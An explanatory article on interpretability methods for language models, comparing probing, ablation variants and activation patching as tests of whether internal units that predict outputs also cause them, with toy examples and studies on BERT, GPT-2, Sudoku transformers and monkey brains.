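# Ablation as a test of whether units that predict a model's later outputs also cause them

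## What it means for a unit to predict an output and to cause it

Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher disables one part of a neural network and measures how the network's output changes, to find out what that part does. In work on language models, ablation is a method of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes between input and output.

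Researchers often start with a method less invasive than ablation, which is to record a model's activations as it runs and look for any that predict its later output. From some parts of a model, an observer can predict a rhyme word well before it appears, the answer to a problem before the model has finished its working, or a made-up fact. A signal like this could help cause the output, or it could be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. Ablation looks like the obvious way to find out which, and much of the disagreement about whether it works comes from people using "depends on", "needs" and "causes" to mean different things.

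### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026), a transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text, but the computation at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately. Each component adds its result to the vector already at that position, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

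After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick a token and add it to the end of the text. The whole process then runs again for the next token, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

A unit here is any internal part of a model that a researcher can measure and alter separately, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the candidates in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. The smallest is the neuron, a single number inside an MLP that scales a fixed vector before the model adds it to the residual stream. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention component, each with its own pattern of which earlier positions it draws on. Neurons and heads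 are built into the model, but researchers have to find the other common units. A direction is a line through the space of activations. If h is the residual stream at some position and d is a vector of length one, the direction's value there is the product h·d, to which thousands of neurons may each contribute a little. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction from a large learned dictionary. To get one, researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activations using only a few dictionary entries at a time. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational because this training doesn't check whether the model uses the entries.

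The output also needs a measure, and the most common is the margin, the difference between the logits of two competing tokens. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it might be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when measures disagree. The residual stream is a sum, so a unit that adds to it shifts the margin by a roughly fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The margin also shows partial effects that don't change the top answer. However, an edit that merely damages the model can still increase the margin by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers individually as well.

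### Prediction

A unit is predictive if an observer can use it to forecast the output better than chance, or better than a stated baseline, on a stated set of inputs. Researchers usually test this with a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping from a system's activations over a set of inputs to a target the researcher has defined independently of the system. Most probes are linear, which means they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

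A toy network shows how little this establishes. Its input x is +1 or −1, equally often. It has three units:

- Unit A takes the value x.
- Unit B also takes the value x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so nothing later in the network receives it.
- Unit C takes the value 1 whatever the input.

The output is A × C, which always equals x. It serves as a margin, so the model answers "yes" when it is positive and "no" when it is negative.

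Probes on A and B both predict the answer every time, while a probe on C does no better than chance. Because A and B have identical values on every input, no probe could show that the network uses only one of them.

Real networks have the same problem, though less cleanly. Ivanova and colleagues describe what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". If each stage of a system computes its activations only from the stage before, then anything a sufficiently powerful probe can decode late in the system it can also decode early. Objects can therefore be decoded from the retina, even though the retina does not recognise them. Similarly, when an unrestricted probe predicts a late output from early activations, the probe may be computing the output itself from information that the model has not yet processed. Restricting the probe to linear mappings reduces this risk, but a linear probe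 on B still predicts the output perfectly. Ivanova and colleagues also cite experiments in which probes recovered a property present in a random half of the inputs, which suggests that a model can encode information irrelevant to its task.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

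### Cause, necessity and sufficiency

To show that a unit causes an output as well as predicting it, a researcher has to change the unit. Millière and Buckner describe the interventionist account of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. Neural networks suit this account unusually well because an experimenter can overwrite any number in them and rerun the rest of the computation.

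Write m(x) for the margin on input x, u(x) for the value of unit u on that input, and m(x | u ← v) for the margin when the experimenter sets u to v and lets everything after it recompute. The effect of the intervention is then

m(x) − m(x | u ← v).

Mueller and colleagues call this quantity the indirect effect because it concerns the input's influence on the output through u. The formula does not specify v, and the common interventions differ only in how v is chosen.

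| Intervention | Margin after the intervention | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | m(x \| u ← 0) | zero |
| Mean ablation | m(x \| u ← E[u(X′)]) | the average over a stated set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | m(x \| u ← u(X′)) | the value on an input X′ drawn at random from that set |
| Activation patching | m(x \| u ← u(x′)) | the value on one chosen input x′ |

In a typical patching experiment, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", stores the activations, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one unit with its stored value. If the margin moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the unit carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

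In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, so that the unit no longer holds any information about it. Of the methods in this table, zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Patching from a chosen input generally isn't, since the experimenter picks x′ to match x in most respects. In the toy network, patching A from the opposite input always sets it to −x, which carries as much information about x as x itself does.

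Choosing a replacement value makes two causal claims precise. A unit is necessary for an output if removing the unit changes the output. It is sufficient if changing only its value, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the output. Both claims mean little unless they specify the set of inputs and the intervention used.

A unit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. The experimenter has a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In an OR gate, a later unit switches on when either of two earlier units does. Copying one of the early units from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, so each is sufficient. Copying one from the corrupted run into the clean run leaves the behaviour intact, because the other still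 works, so neither is necessary. In an AND gate, the later unit needs both early units, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. An experimenter who patches one unit at a time, and in only one direction, would find both early units in one kind of circuit and neither in the other.

### The three units under each intervention

The table below gives the toy network's output under three of the interventions. The mean is over the two inputs, so it is 0 for A and B and 1 for C.

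| Unit | Predicts the output? | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching from the opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = x | yes, every time | 0, answer lost | 0, answer lost | −x, answer reversed |
| B = x, no outgoing weight | yes, every time | x, no change | x, no change | x, no change |
| C = 1 | no | 0, answer lost | x, no change | x, no change |

Resample ablation agrees with the last two columns about B and C, and leaves A giving the right answer half of the time.

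A is the easy case. It predicts the output, the output fails without it, and changing it alone reverses the answer.

B predicts the output but is not needed to produce it. Some researchers think they have found its counterparts in real models. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested the neurons whose activity best predicted that a model would make up an answer, which were fewer than 0.1% of the MLP neurons. Setting them to zero in three models changed the rate of made-up answers by 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.316). But in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), suppressing such neurons shifted accuracy more than suppressing random ones did, even if the selected neurons were stand-ins for a larger correlated group. Real units with exactly no influence are probably rare. A more realistic worry is that a unit has much less influence than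 its predictive power suggests.

C never varies, so it predicts nothing, yet zeroing it destroys the output as thoroughly as zeroing A does. C held no information about x, so the ablation can't have deleted any. The damage comes entirely from setting C to zero, a value it never takes when the network runs normally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Replacing C's value with its average avoids the problem here because C is constant, so the replacement changes nothing.

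On the interventionist account, C is as much a cause of the output as A, because setting C to −1 by hand reverses every answer. But C doesn't explain why the network answers "yes" to one input and "no" to the other. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, formalises this distinction for an idealised network whose units add their contributions to the output. Patching a unit moves the output in proportion to the unit's contrast, which is the difference between its values on the two inputs, while deleting it moves the output in proportion to its level, which is its value on the one input. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other. C has a level of 1 and a contrast of 0, while A, patched from +1 into −1, has a level of −1 and a contrast of 2.

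So each method misses one distinction, even in a network this small. A probe doesn't distinguish A from B, zero ablation doesn't distinguish A from C, and patching doesn't distinguish B from C.

The results also depend on which inputs the experimenter chooses. If every input is x = +1, the average of A is 1, so mean ablation changes nothing and A no longer looks necessary. In a realistic example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the units that distinguish the two politicians. It misses any unit that makes the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one. Such a unit behaves like C on this pair of prompts but might behave like A on a wider set.

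### Why later outputs are harder than the next token

If the output is the next token, the experimenter edits a unit, lets the same run finish and compares the logits. For a later token, the model runs several more times between the edit and the result, and the edit can affect those runs in two ways.

One way a unit can affect a later output is by changing the text generated before it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that predictions beyond the next token depend on both the prompt and what the model has generated since. If editing a unit changes the model's answer from "Yes" to "No", the model will probably go on to give reasons for "No", even if the unit held no information about those reasons.

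The other route is through stored activations. During generation, a model stores keys and values for every earlier position. Keys determine how much weight attention gives a position, and values hold the content that attention passes along. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains that these vectors do not change when a new token arrives, so storing them avoids recomputing them and makes the computation for each new token grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. In an unedited model, the text fully determines the stored keys and values. But if a unit is edited, the keys and values computed after that unit still reflect the edit once it ends, even if the visible text is exactly what it would have been without the edit.

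The toy network can show both routes if it produces a second token. In a copying version, the second token repeats the first. In a storing version, B gains an outgoing weight that takes effect only at the second step, and the second token follows the sign of B. A and B predict the second token perfectly in both versions. In the copying version, patching A reverses both tokens, but the second returns to its original value if the experimenter restores the original first token. In the storing version, patching B reverses only the second token, so an experimenter who measured only the first would have concluded that B has no effect.

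Researchers can separate the effects of the stored activations and the altered text by blocking one route at a time. To measure the effect of the stored activations, they can keep the edited store but force the model to continue from the original tokens. They can then give the altered text to an unedited model to measure the effect of the text alone.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) demonstrates the stored route in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Asked for an integer from 1 to 30, the model answered 17. When Huang and Liu raised the activation of a single neuron just before the answer, the model answered 15 instead. It produced "1" first in both cases, and the edit had ended before the model processed that digit, so the text could not have carried the difference. When they exchanged the affected keys and values between the two runs, the predictions for the second digit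 swapped exactly. They had selected this prompt because the answer changed, and it was a near tie before the edit, with a margin of 0.39 between 17 and 15, against a median of nearly 20 across their eighteen prompts. On another prompt, a slightly larger edit reduced the margin between the digits 7 and 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. The experiment shows that the route exists, but not how often it decides an answer.

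In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) measured how often changing a model's stored activations changes its later output. They studied Gemma4-12B on additions and subtractions with results below 100, and isolated thirteen directions that encode the result but don't feed directly into the digit scores. They replaced the values along these directions with those for another number with the same first digit, such as 57 for 52, and kept that first digit fixed in the text. The model's top choice for the next digit became the swapped-in one in 77.6% of cases. When the values came from an unrelated number with the same first digit, the target digit's probability was only 2%. Two-digit arithmetic is a narrow task, but because the text was held constant, the stored activations seem to be the only plausible cause of the change.

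A unit can act through the store without being part of any preparation for a later token. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something now that is useful only later, from breadcrumbs, where what the model computes for the present token also happens to be useful later. In the storing version, B is a case of pre-caching. If the second token depended on the stored value of A instead, A would be a breadcrumb. Both units would predict the second token and be necessary for it, so ablating either one and looking only at the second token would not distinguish them. Looking at the first token as well would, because only ablating A would affect it.

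### Four views of the right test

Researchers who accept all of these definitions still disagree about which experiment should count. There are roughly four positions.

- Remove the unit: Li and Janson measure a unit's importance by how well the model could still do its task if the unit held no information about the input.
- Exchange its value: Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations, because it varies one fact about the input, controls for the others, and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.
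- Remove all copies of the information: Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that a test of necessity has to make the information unavailable throughout the layer, which zeroing A would not do in the toy network, since a new probe could still recover x from B.
- Accept prediction without a causal role: on this view a unit like B is a perfectly good warning light, and someone who only wants to know what the model is about to do has no need to show that the unit helps to bring it about.

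## The case for removing the unit

The main argument for ablation is that overwriting a unit with a value unrelated to the input removes the information the unit carried. If the output depends on that information, it should get worse on at least some inputs. If the rest of the network doesn't use the unit, the output should stay the same. Ablation can therefore distinguish units A and B of the toy network, which a probe can't.

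Li and Janson make this argument measurable by comparing the model's loss (a number that grows as its predictions get worse) before and after a total ablation of one component. The result is on the same scale for every component, so a researcher can compare a single neuron with a whole layer. Removal also needs no second input, whereas activation patching relies on closely matched pairs of prompts. Li and Janson point out that such pairs are fairly easy to write for toy tasks but may be impossible for broader behaviours. For example, it isn't obvious what text would form a matched pair with a page from a novel.

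If ablating a unit doesn't change the model's output, the unit wasn't necessary on those inputs. It may still normally contribute to the output, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. If the output does change, that suggests the model was using the unit's information, but the replacement value can also disrupt the output by itself.

### From brain lesions to networks

Neuroscientists made this argument about brains long before anyone applied it to language models. They damage or silence an area and see which abilities suffer. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, ran this test on both a strong predictor and a weak one. Two rhesus macaques watched a moving pattern for about a second, judged its overall direction, and reported it by looking at one of two targets. The researchers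 recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity climbs during a trial as if it were adding up the evidence.

A neuron's choice probability measures how well its activity predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is held constant. Chance is 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP neurons predicted the choice better on average.

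Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that inhibits nerve cells. Over six sessions, silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Over 21 sessions, silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.16), and didn't bias the choices towards either target. The drug had worked, because electrodes a millimetre from the injection showed that the neurons had gone quiet. It also changed behaviour in another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets and chose the one on the affected side less often.

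Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) later silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and did find a bias against targets on the affected side (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*). In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent, so other tissue had presumably taken over. LIP may therefore contribute to these decisions after all. But Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent effect on sensitivity, which collapsed when Katz and colleagues silenced MT. Accurate judgement still seems to depend less on LIP than on MT, even though LIP activity predicted choices better.

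In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how strongly it favoured one class of image, poorly predicted how much the network's accuracy depended on it. Zhou and colleagues replied the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that overall accuracy was too coarse a measure, because ablating one unit hardly changed it but could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. A researcher who averages over many kinds of output can easily miss a unit that is necessary for one of them.

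### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the argument to language models, but removed a property instead of a component. They studied BERT, an older model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, and asked whether it uses grammatical properties such as part of speech. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from BERT's vector for each word, which has 768 numbers.
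2. Project the vectors so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe relied on.
3. Train another probe on what remains and repeat, until no probe beats guessing the commonest label by more than a point (a procedure called iterative nullspace projection).
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still gives the right word.

Removing hundreds of directions would harm a model regardless of what those directions encoded, so for each property Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for words that BERT could see in its input. BERT reproduced about 94% of these words before any directions were removed.

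| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
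| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't predict how much removing that property harmed BERT's word predictions. Probes identified phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, whose removal did the most harm. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and harm was close to zero (p = 0.871), but a correlation across only six properties could hardly have shown anything, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence.

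Each result in this table needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Coarse part of speech is the most convincing case of use, because removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The drop for grammatical relations is larger, but removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations. But when they ran the test on words hidden from BERT, as in its training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, so by their own rule that comparison is no evidence of use.

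Hiding the words also changes the result for phrase boundaries. With the words hidden, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The effects are small, but the conclusion that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds, at best, only when the words are visible.

Removing one property can also remove others that are correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the layer that followed. For fine-grained part of speech, word accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the labels made up for what the model had lost. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably destroyed other information as well.

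### Encoded and used information in single neurons

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in individual neurons. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT and properties such as verb tense and noun gender. They used three methods to rank the 768 neurons by relevance to a property. Two methods used probes, and the third ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

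Gaussian, a method that ranks neurons using a probe, generally gave the most accurate probes, particularly when they used only a few neurons. Antverg and Belinkov then altered the top-ranked neurons and counted how often the model produced the same word with only the property changed, such as "made" for "makes". On this measure, ranking neurons by simple averages usually worked best and Gaussian usually worked worst. For the number (singular or plural) of Spanish words at the last layer, altering 80 neurons chosen by averages produced the intended change in 40% of cases, compared with 16% for 140 neurons chosen by Gaussian. The neurons that best predict a property overlap only partly with those that change it in the output.

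This supports the distinction between presence and use, but Antverg and Belinkov found it by shifting neurons' values, not by ablation. They had tried ablation first, setting neurons to zero, and learned almost nothing from it. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 without affecting the output. When they zeroed more, the model mostly produced common words or stray punctuation, and the choice of ranking made no clear difference. They then shifted each neuron from its average for one value of the property towards its average for another, which had a much clearer effect. At layer 2, zeroing 50 neurons related to Spanish gender caused errors on 1% of words, none of them a change of gender. Shifting 50 neurons from the same ranking caused errors on 49%, and in 37% of cases the model gave the right word in the wrong gender.

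That result is a difficulty for the view that removal is the natural test of whether a model uses a unit. But in the reported results, Antverg and Belinkov used large shifts, moving the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between the two averages and lower-ranked ones by less. Such shifts show that these neurons can change a word's gender, but are weaker evidence that the model relies on them at their ordinary values.

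### Ninety-one neurons in a Sudoku solver

The best recent case for ablation comes from a small transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each move is a single token that names a cell and a digit, so there are 729 possible moves. The trained model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

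The experiment concerns the simplest kind of move, filling a naked single, which is an empty cell whose row, column and box rule out every digit except one. Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the last MLP for neurons that were much more active when a particular cell was a naked single than when it had any other number of possible digits. They found 91 such neurons, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. Since the training solutions fill in all the naked singles before any harder moves, an observer who saw one of these neurons fire could predict that the model would soon fill the corresponding cell.

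In 98.8% of about 1.07 million cases, the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine for its cell before the last MLP ran, so the neuron doesn't choose the digit. Its outgoing weights raise all nine scores by nearly the same amount, which keeps their order but lifts that cell's moves above those for other cells. If this account is right, removing the neuron should make the model fill the cell later without interfering with how it handles other cells.

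Kniazev and Fijalkow ran an ablation test on 1,000 held-out board states, each with two naked singles. In each state they took the cell that the model was about to fill and set the neuron or neurons for that cell to their average activation. The logit of that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59, while the logit of the other cell's correct digit rose by 0.66. Before the ablation, the model had divided its probability roughly evenly between the two moves. Afterwards, most of it went to the other cell.

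The second cell is a useful control because it was on the same board in the same run. If the ablation had disrupted the whole last layer, the model's prediction for the other naked single should have worsened too, since the model handles it by the same method and its score passes through the same final steps. Comparing cells on different boards would not have ruled out that some boards are more sensitive to ablation. Katz and colleagues used a similar check in MT. In the same session, they moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, and the monkey's performance recovered. This ruled out drowsiness or a general loss of attention.

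The ablation result is also more convincing because Kniazev and Fijalkow picked the neurons by their activity, not by the effect of removing them. Anyone who searches thousands of neurons for the largest ablation effects will find some large ones by chance. Here, the neurons' activity and weights had already suggested what the ablation would do.

This is about as clean as an ablation result gets, but the conditions favoured it. The model is small, it has one task with exact rules, and nearly every cell has its own neuron. Kniazev and Fijalkow haven't tested whether the same neurons appear in models of other sizes. The output was also the next token, so nothing had to last through several more runs of the model, as it would for a rhyme or a final answer.

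### Whether a large effect shows use or damage

Any large ablation effect might come entirely from the replacement value, as the damage from zeroing unit C did in the toy network. A network is trained only on a unit's normal range of values, so it may not behave sensibly when the unit takes a value it has never had before.

Li and Janson divide the harm done by an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of whatever the unit conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the value that replaces the unit's output. That value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training. Only deletion is evidence that the model was using the unit's information.

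Their solution is to choose the replacement that does the least harm. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on input x and f(x | u ← a) for its prediction when unit u is set to the constant a. For a measure of difference L, the expected cost of using a is

g(a) = E[ L( f(X | u ← a), f(X) ) ],

where the average runs over inputs X from the task. Optimal ablation sets the unit to the constant a\* that makes g(a) smallest.

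No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the unit's value with the constant a\*. If another method draws its replacement V at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is the average of g(V), which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a\*). Both methods leave the unit with no information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

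To see what this correction does in the toy network, let L be the squared difference between the outputs before and after the ablation, and suppose the two inputs are equally likely.

| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B = x, no outgoing weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Optimal ablation increases the loss only for A, the one unit whose information the network uses. Resampling A increases the loss twice as much, because half of the time it gives the network the value from the opposite input, and the network returns the wrong answer with high confidence.

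Mean ablation gives the right result here, but only because C is constant. Suppose the network also had a unit D that was sometimes +1 and sometimes −1, and the output was A × C × D². D would make no difference to the output, since D² is always 1. But D's average could be 0, a value it never takes, and setting D to 0 would make the output 0. Optimal ablation would set D to +1 or −1, which would leave the output unchanged.

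Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP layer in turn and compared how much performance dropped under each method. For the median component, the table shows the drop under optimal ablation as a fraction of the drop under each method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from patching in activations from the same sentence with other names.

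| Replacement | Cost remaining under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component on this task, the replacement value accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent importance under mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths under zero ablation. But the median component may not matter much to this task. When deleting a component does little harm to performance, even a modest effect from the replacement value makes up most of the total, so these percentages may exaggerate the problem for the components that researchers care about most.

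Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Some units may have no neutral value, so even the best constant would distort the rest of the network's computation a little. The constant is also fitted to the task, so if every prompt in the set called for the same answer, the best constant could supply that answer, and a unit that normally produces it would look unnecessary.

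The choice of replacement value matters more when an experimenter replaces a large part of the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced random sets of attention neurons in four models. The language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token with 60% accuracy before any neurons were replaced. Accuracy fell to 48% with half of these neurons set to zero, 50% with them set to their averages, and 51% with each set to its most common value. When the replacement values came from runs on random characters, random tokens or generated text, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%. All these replacements removed the information in half of the neurons, so the large gap must come from the values used. Zero did well because most of these neurons have values centred near zero, which may not be true of other kinds of unit. No value was best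 in every model. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the most common value did the least harm with half of the neurons replaced, but zero did less harm than the most common value with 90% replaced.

A more recent result suggests the opposite. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a twelve-layer model of the same design as GPT-2 small and ranked its components (MLP neurons and individual channels of attention heads) by how much each added to the logit of the predicted token. For the median prediction, removing the top thirteen at the current position was enough to change the model's answer. In every test, removing an equal number of random components changed at most 5% of answers. The share of predictions that changed differed by no more than seven percentage points across zero, mean and resample ablation.

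These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Li and Janson measured how far the model's predictions moved when they ablated a typical component. Oskin counted how often the top answer changed when the components that contributed most to it were ablated. If a component adds an unusually large amount to the winning token, then zero, the average and a value from another input will probably all be much smaller, so the answer loses that support whichever replacement is used. But Oskin found that the replacement mattered a great deal in the opposite test, which keeps a few components and replaces all the others at that position. The effect of the replacement value seems to depend on how many components are replaced and on whether the researcher wants to know if the answer changes or how important a component is. On Oskin's evidence, a claim about whether the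 answer changes can hold across different replacement values. Measuring a component's importance requires optimal ablation or something like it.

The Sudoku neurons look like Oskin's strong contributors. Each is active when its cell is a naked single and inactive otherwise, so its average over many boards is probably close to its inactive value. Setting it to that average may therefore signal to the last stage of the network that the cell isn't a naked single. In Li and Janson's terms, that would be partly spoofing, because the replacement carries definite but false information. However, the network receives this signal on most boards, so the fall of 11.4 is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar value. The experiment seems to have shown how the model behaves when it processes the cell as if it weren't a naked single, which is close to what exchanging the neuron's value with another board's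 would have shown.

### Controls for a positive result

The most common control is to remove an equal number of random units. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, a study of how models process stories. They looked for components whose activity rose with a text's narrativity, a score for how much it reads like a story. In Llama-3.1-8B they selected 4,157 neurons, about 0.9% of the total. Ablating these neurons increased the model's prediction errors more on more story-like texts. The increase correlated with narrativity at 0.65, compared with an average of 0.01 for random sets of the same size. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small passed the same selection test but failed this control, because the effect of ablating them was no more related to narrativity than the effect of ablating random heads.

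Removing the same number of random neurons may not be an adequate control. Liu and colleagues chose neurons that, unlike random ones, are more active on stories, so removing them probably alters the model's internal state more on stories than on other texts. That alone could increase errors on stories, even if the model didn't use the neurons' information. A stricter control would remove neurons that are just as active on stories but respond to something other than narrativity itself, perhaps past-tense verbs or proper names.

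It is also important to select the units on one set of inputs and test them on another, because the selection can pick up chance patterns in the sample that an ablation on the same sample will seem to confirm. Liu and colleagues selected their units with 13,530 texts that a language model had scored, then ablated them on 394 different texts with human scores.

A further check is whether ablation mainly harms the abilities the units are thought to support. When Liu and colleagues ablated their selected sparse-autoencoder features, the models got worse at choosing story endings and answering questions about narratives, and the loss was larger than after random ablations. There was no comparable loss on elementary science questions. This check resembles the second cell in the Sudoku experiment but is less controlled, because the science questions are different inputs and may differ in difficulty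 as well as subject.

The choice of output measure can also mislead. Oskin explains that removing components shrinks the residual stream, which the model then rescales before computing its logits, so every logit can grow. The answer's logit may then rise even though its margin over the highest competing logit has shrunk. In some of the models Oskin tested, the changes in the answer's logit and in this margin had opposite signs up to 45% of the time. The margin is the safer measure because a shift common to all the logits cancels out of it. Kniazev and Fijalkow reported raw logits, but they did so for both cells, and the difference between the logits of the two moves changed by about 12, which a uniform shift could not have produced.

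Finally, a researcher can predict whether removing a unit will raise or lower a particular output. Kniazev and Fijalkow thought that certain attention heads in the middle layers, each covering a particular part of the board, lower the logits of illegal moves, such as putting a second 7 in the same row. If so, removing a head should raise the logits of illegal moves in its region. They replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages, and the logits of illegal moves in the matching regions rose by between 0.94 and 1.69. In comparable regions that the heads didn't cover, the logits of illegal moves fell by between 0.11 and 0.22. General damage to the model could have raised or lowered these logits, but it would be unlikely to raise them only in the region that each head covers.

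## The case for exchanging activations between inputs

Researchers who prefer activation patching think of a unit's role as how it contributes to differences in the model's output between inputs. Many of the activations that produce the answer to "The Colosseum is in" would be needed for any landmark. To find the ones that make the answer "Rome" and not "Paris", an experimenter can replace a unit's activation with its value on a prompt about a landmark in Paris and check whether the answer changes to "Paris".

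Patching tends to keep the network closer to its normal states than ablation does, and it also tests a more specific prediction. An ablated network may produce almost any wrong answer, but a successful patch should produce the answer that the other prompt calls for. Antverg and Belinkov saw this difference when they zeroed and then shifted neurons related to Spanish gender.

### Restoring a corrupted run and corrupting a clean one

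In many patching experiments, one prompt is a corrupted version of the other. A corrupted version of the sentence in which Mary gives the apple to John might use three different names, so that no repeated name identifies the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways to patch between such prompts.

Inserting the unit's clean value into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the unit is sufficient on that pair of prompts. Inserting its corrupted value into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. Testing every component takes at least one run per component, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead.

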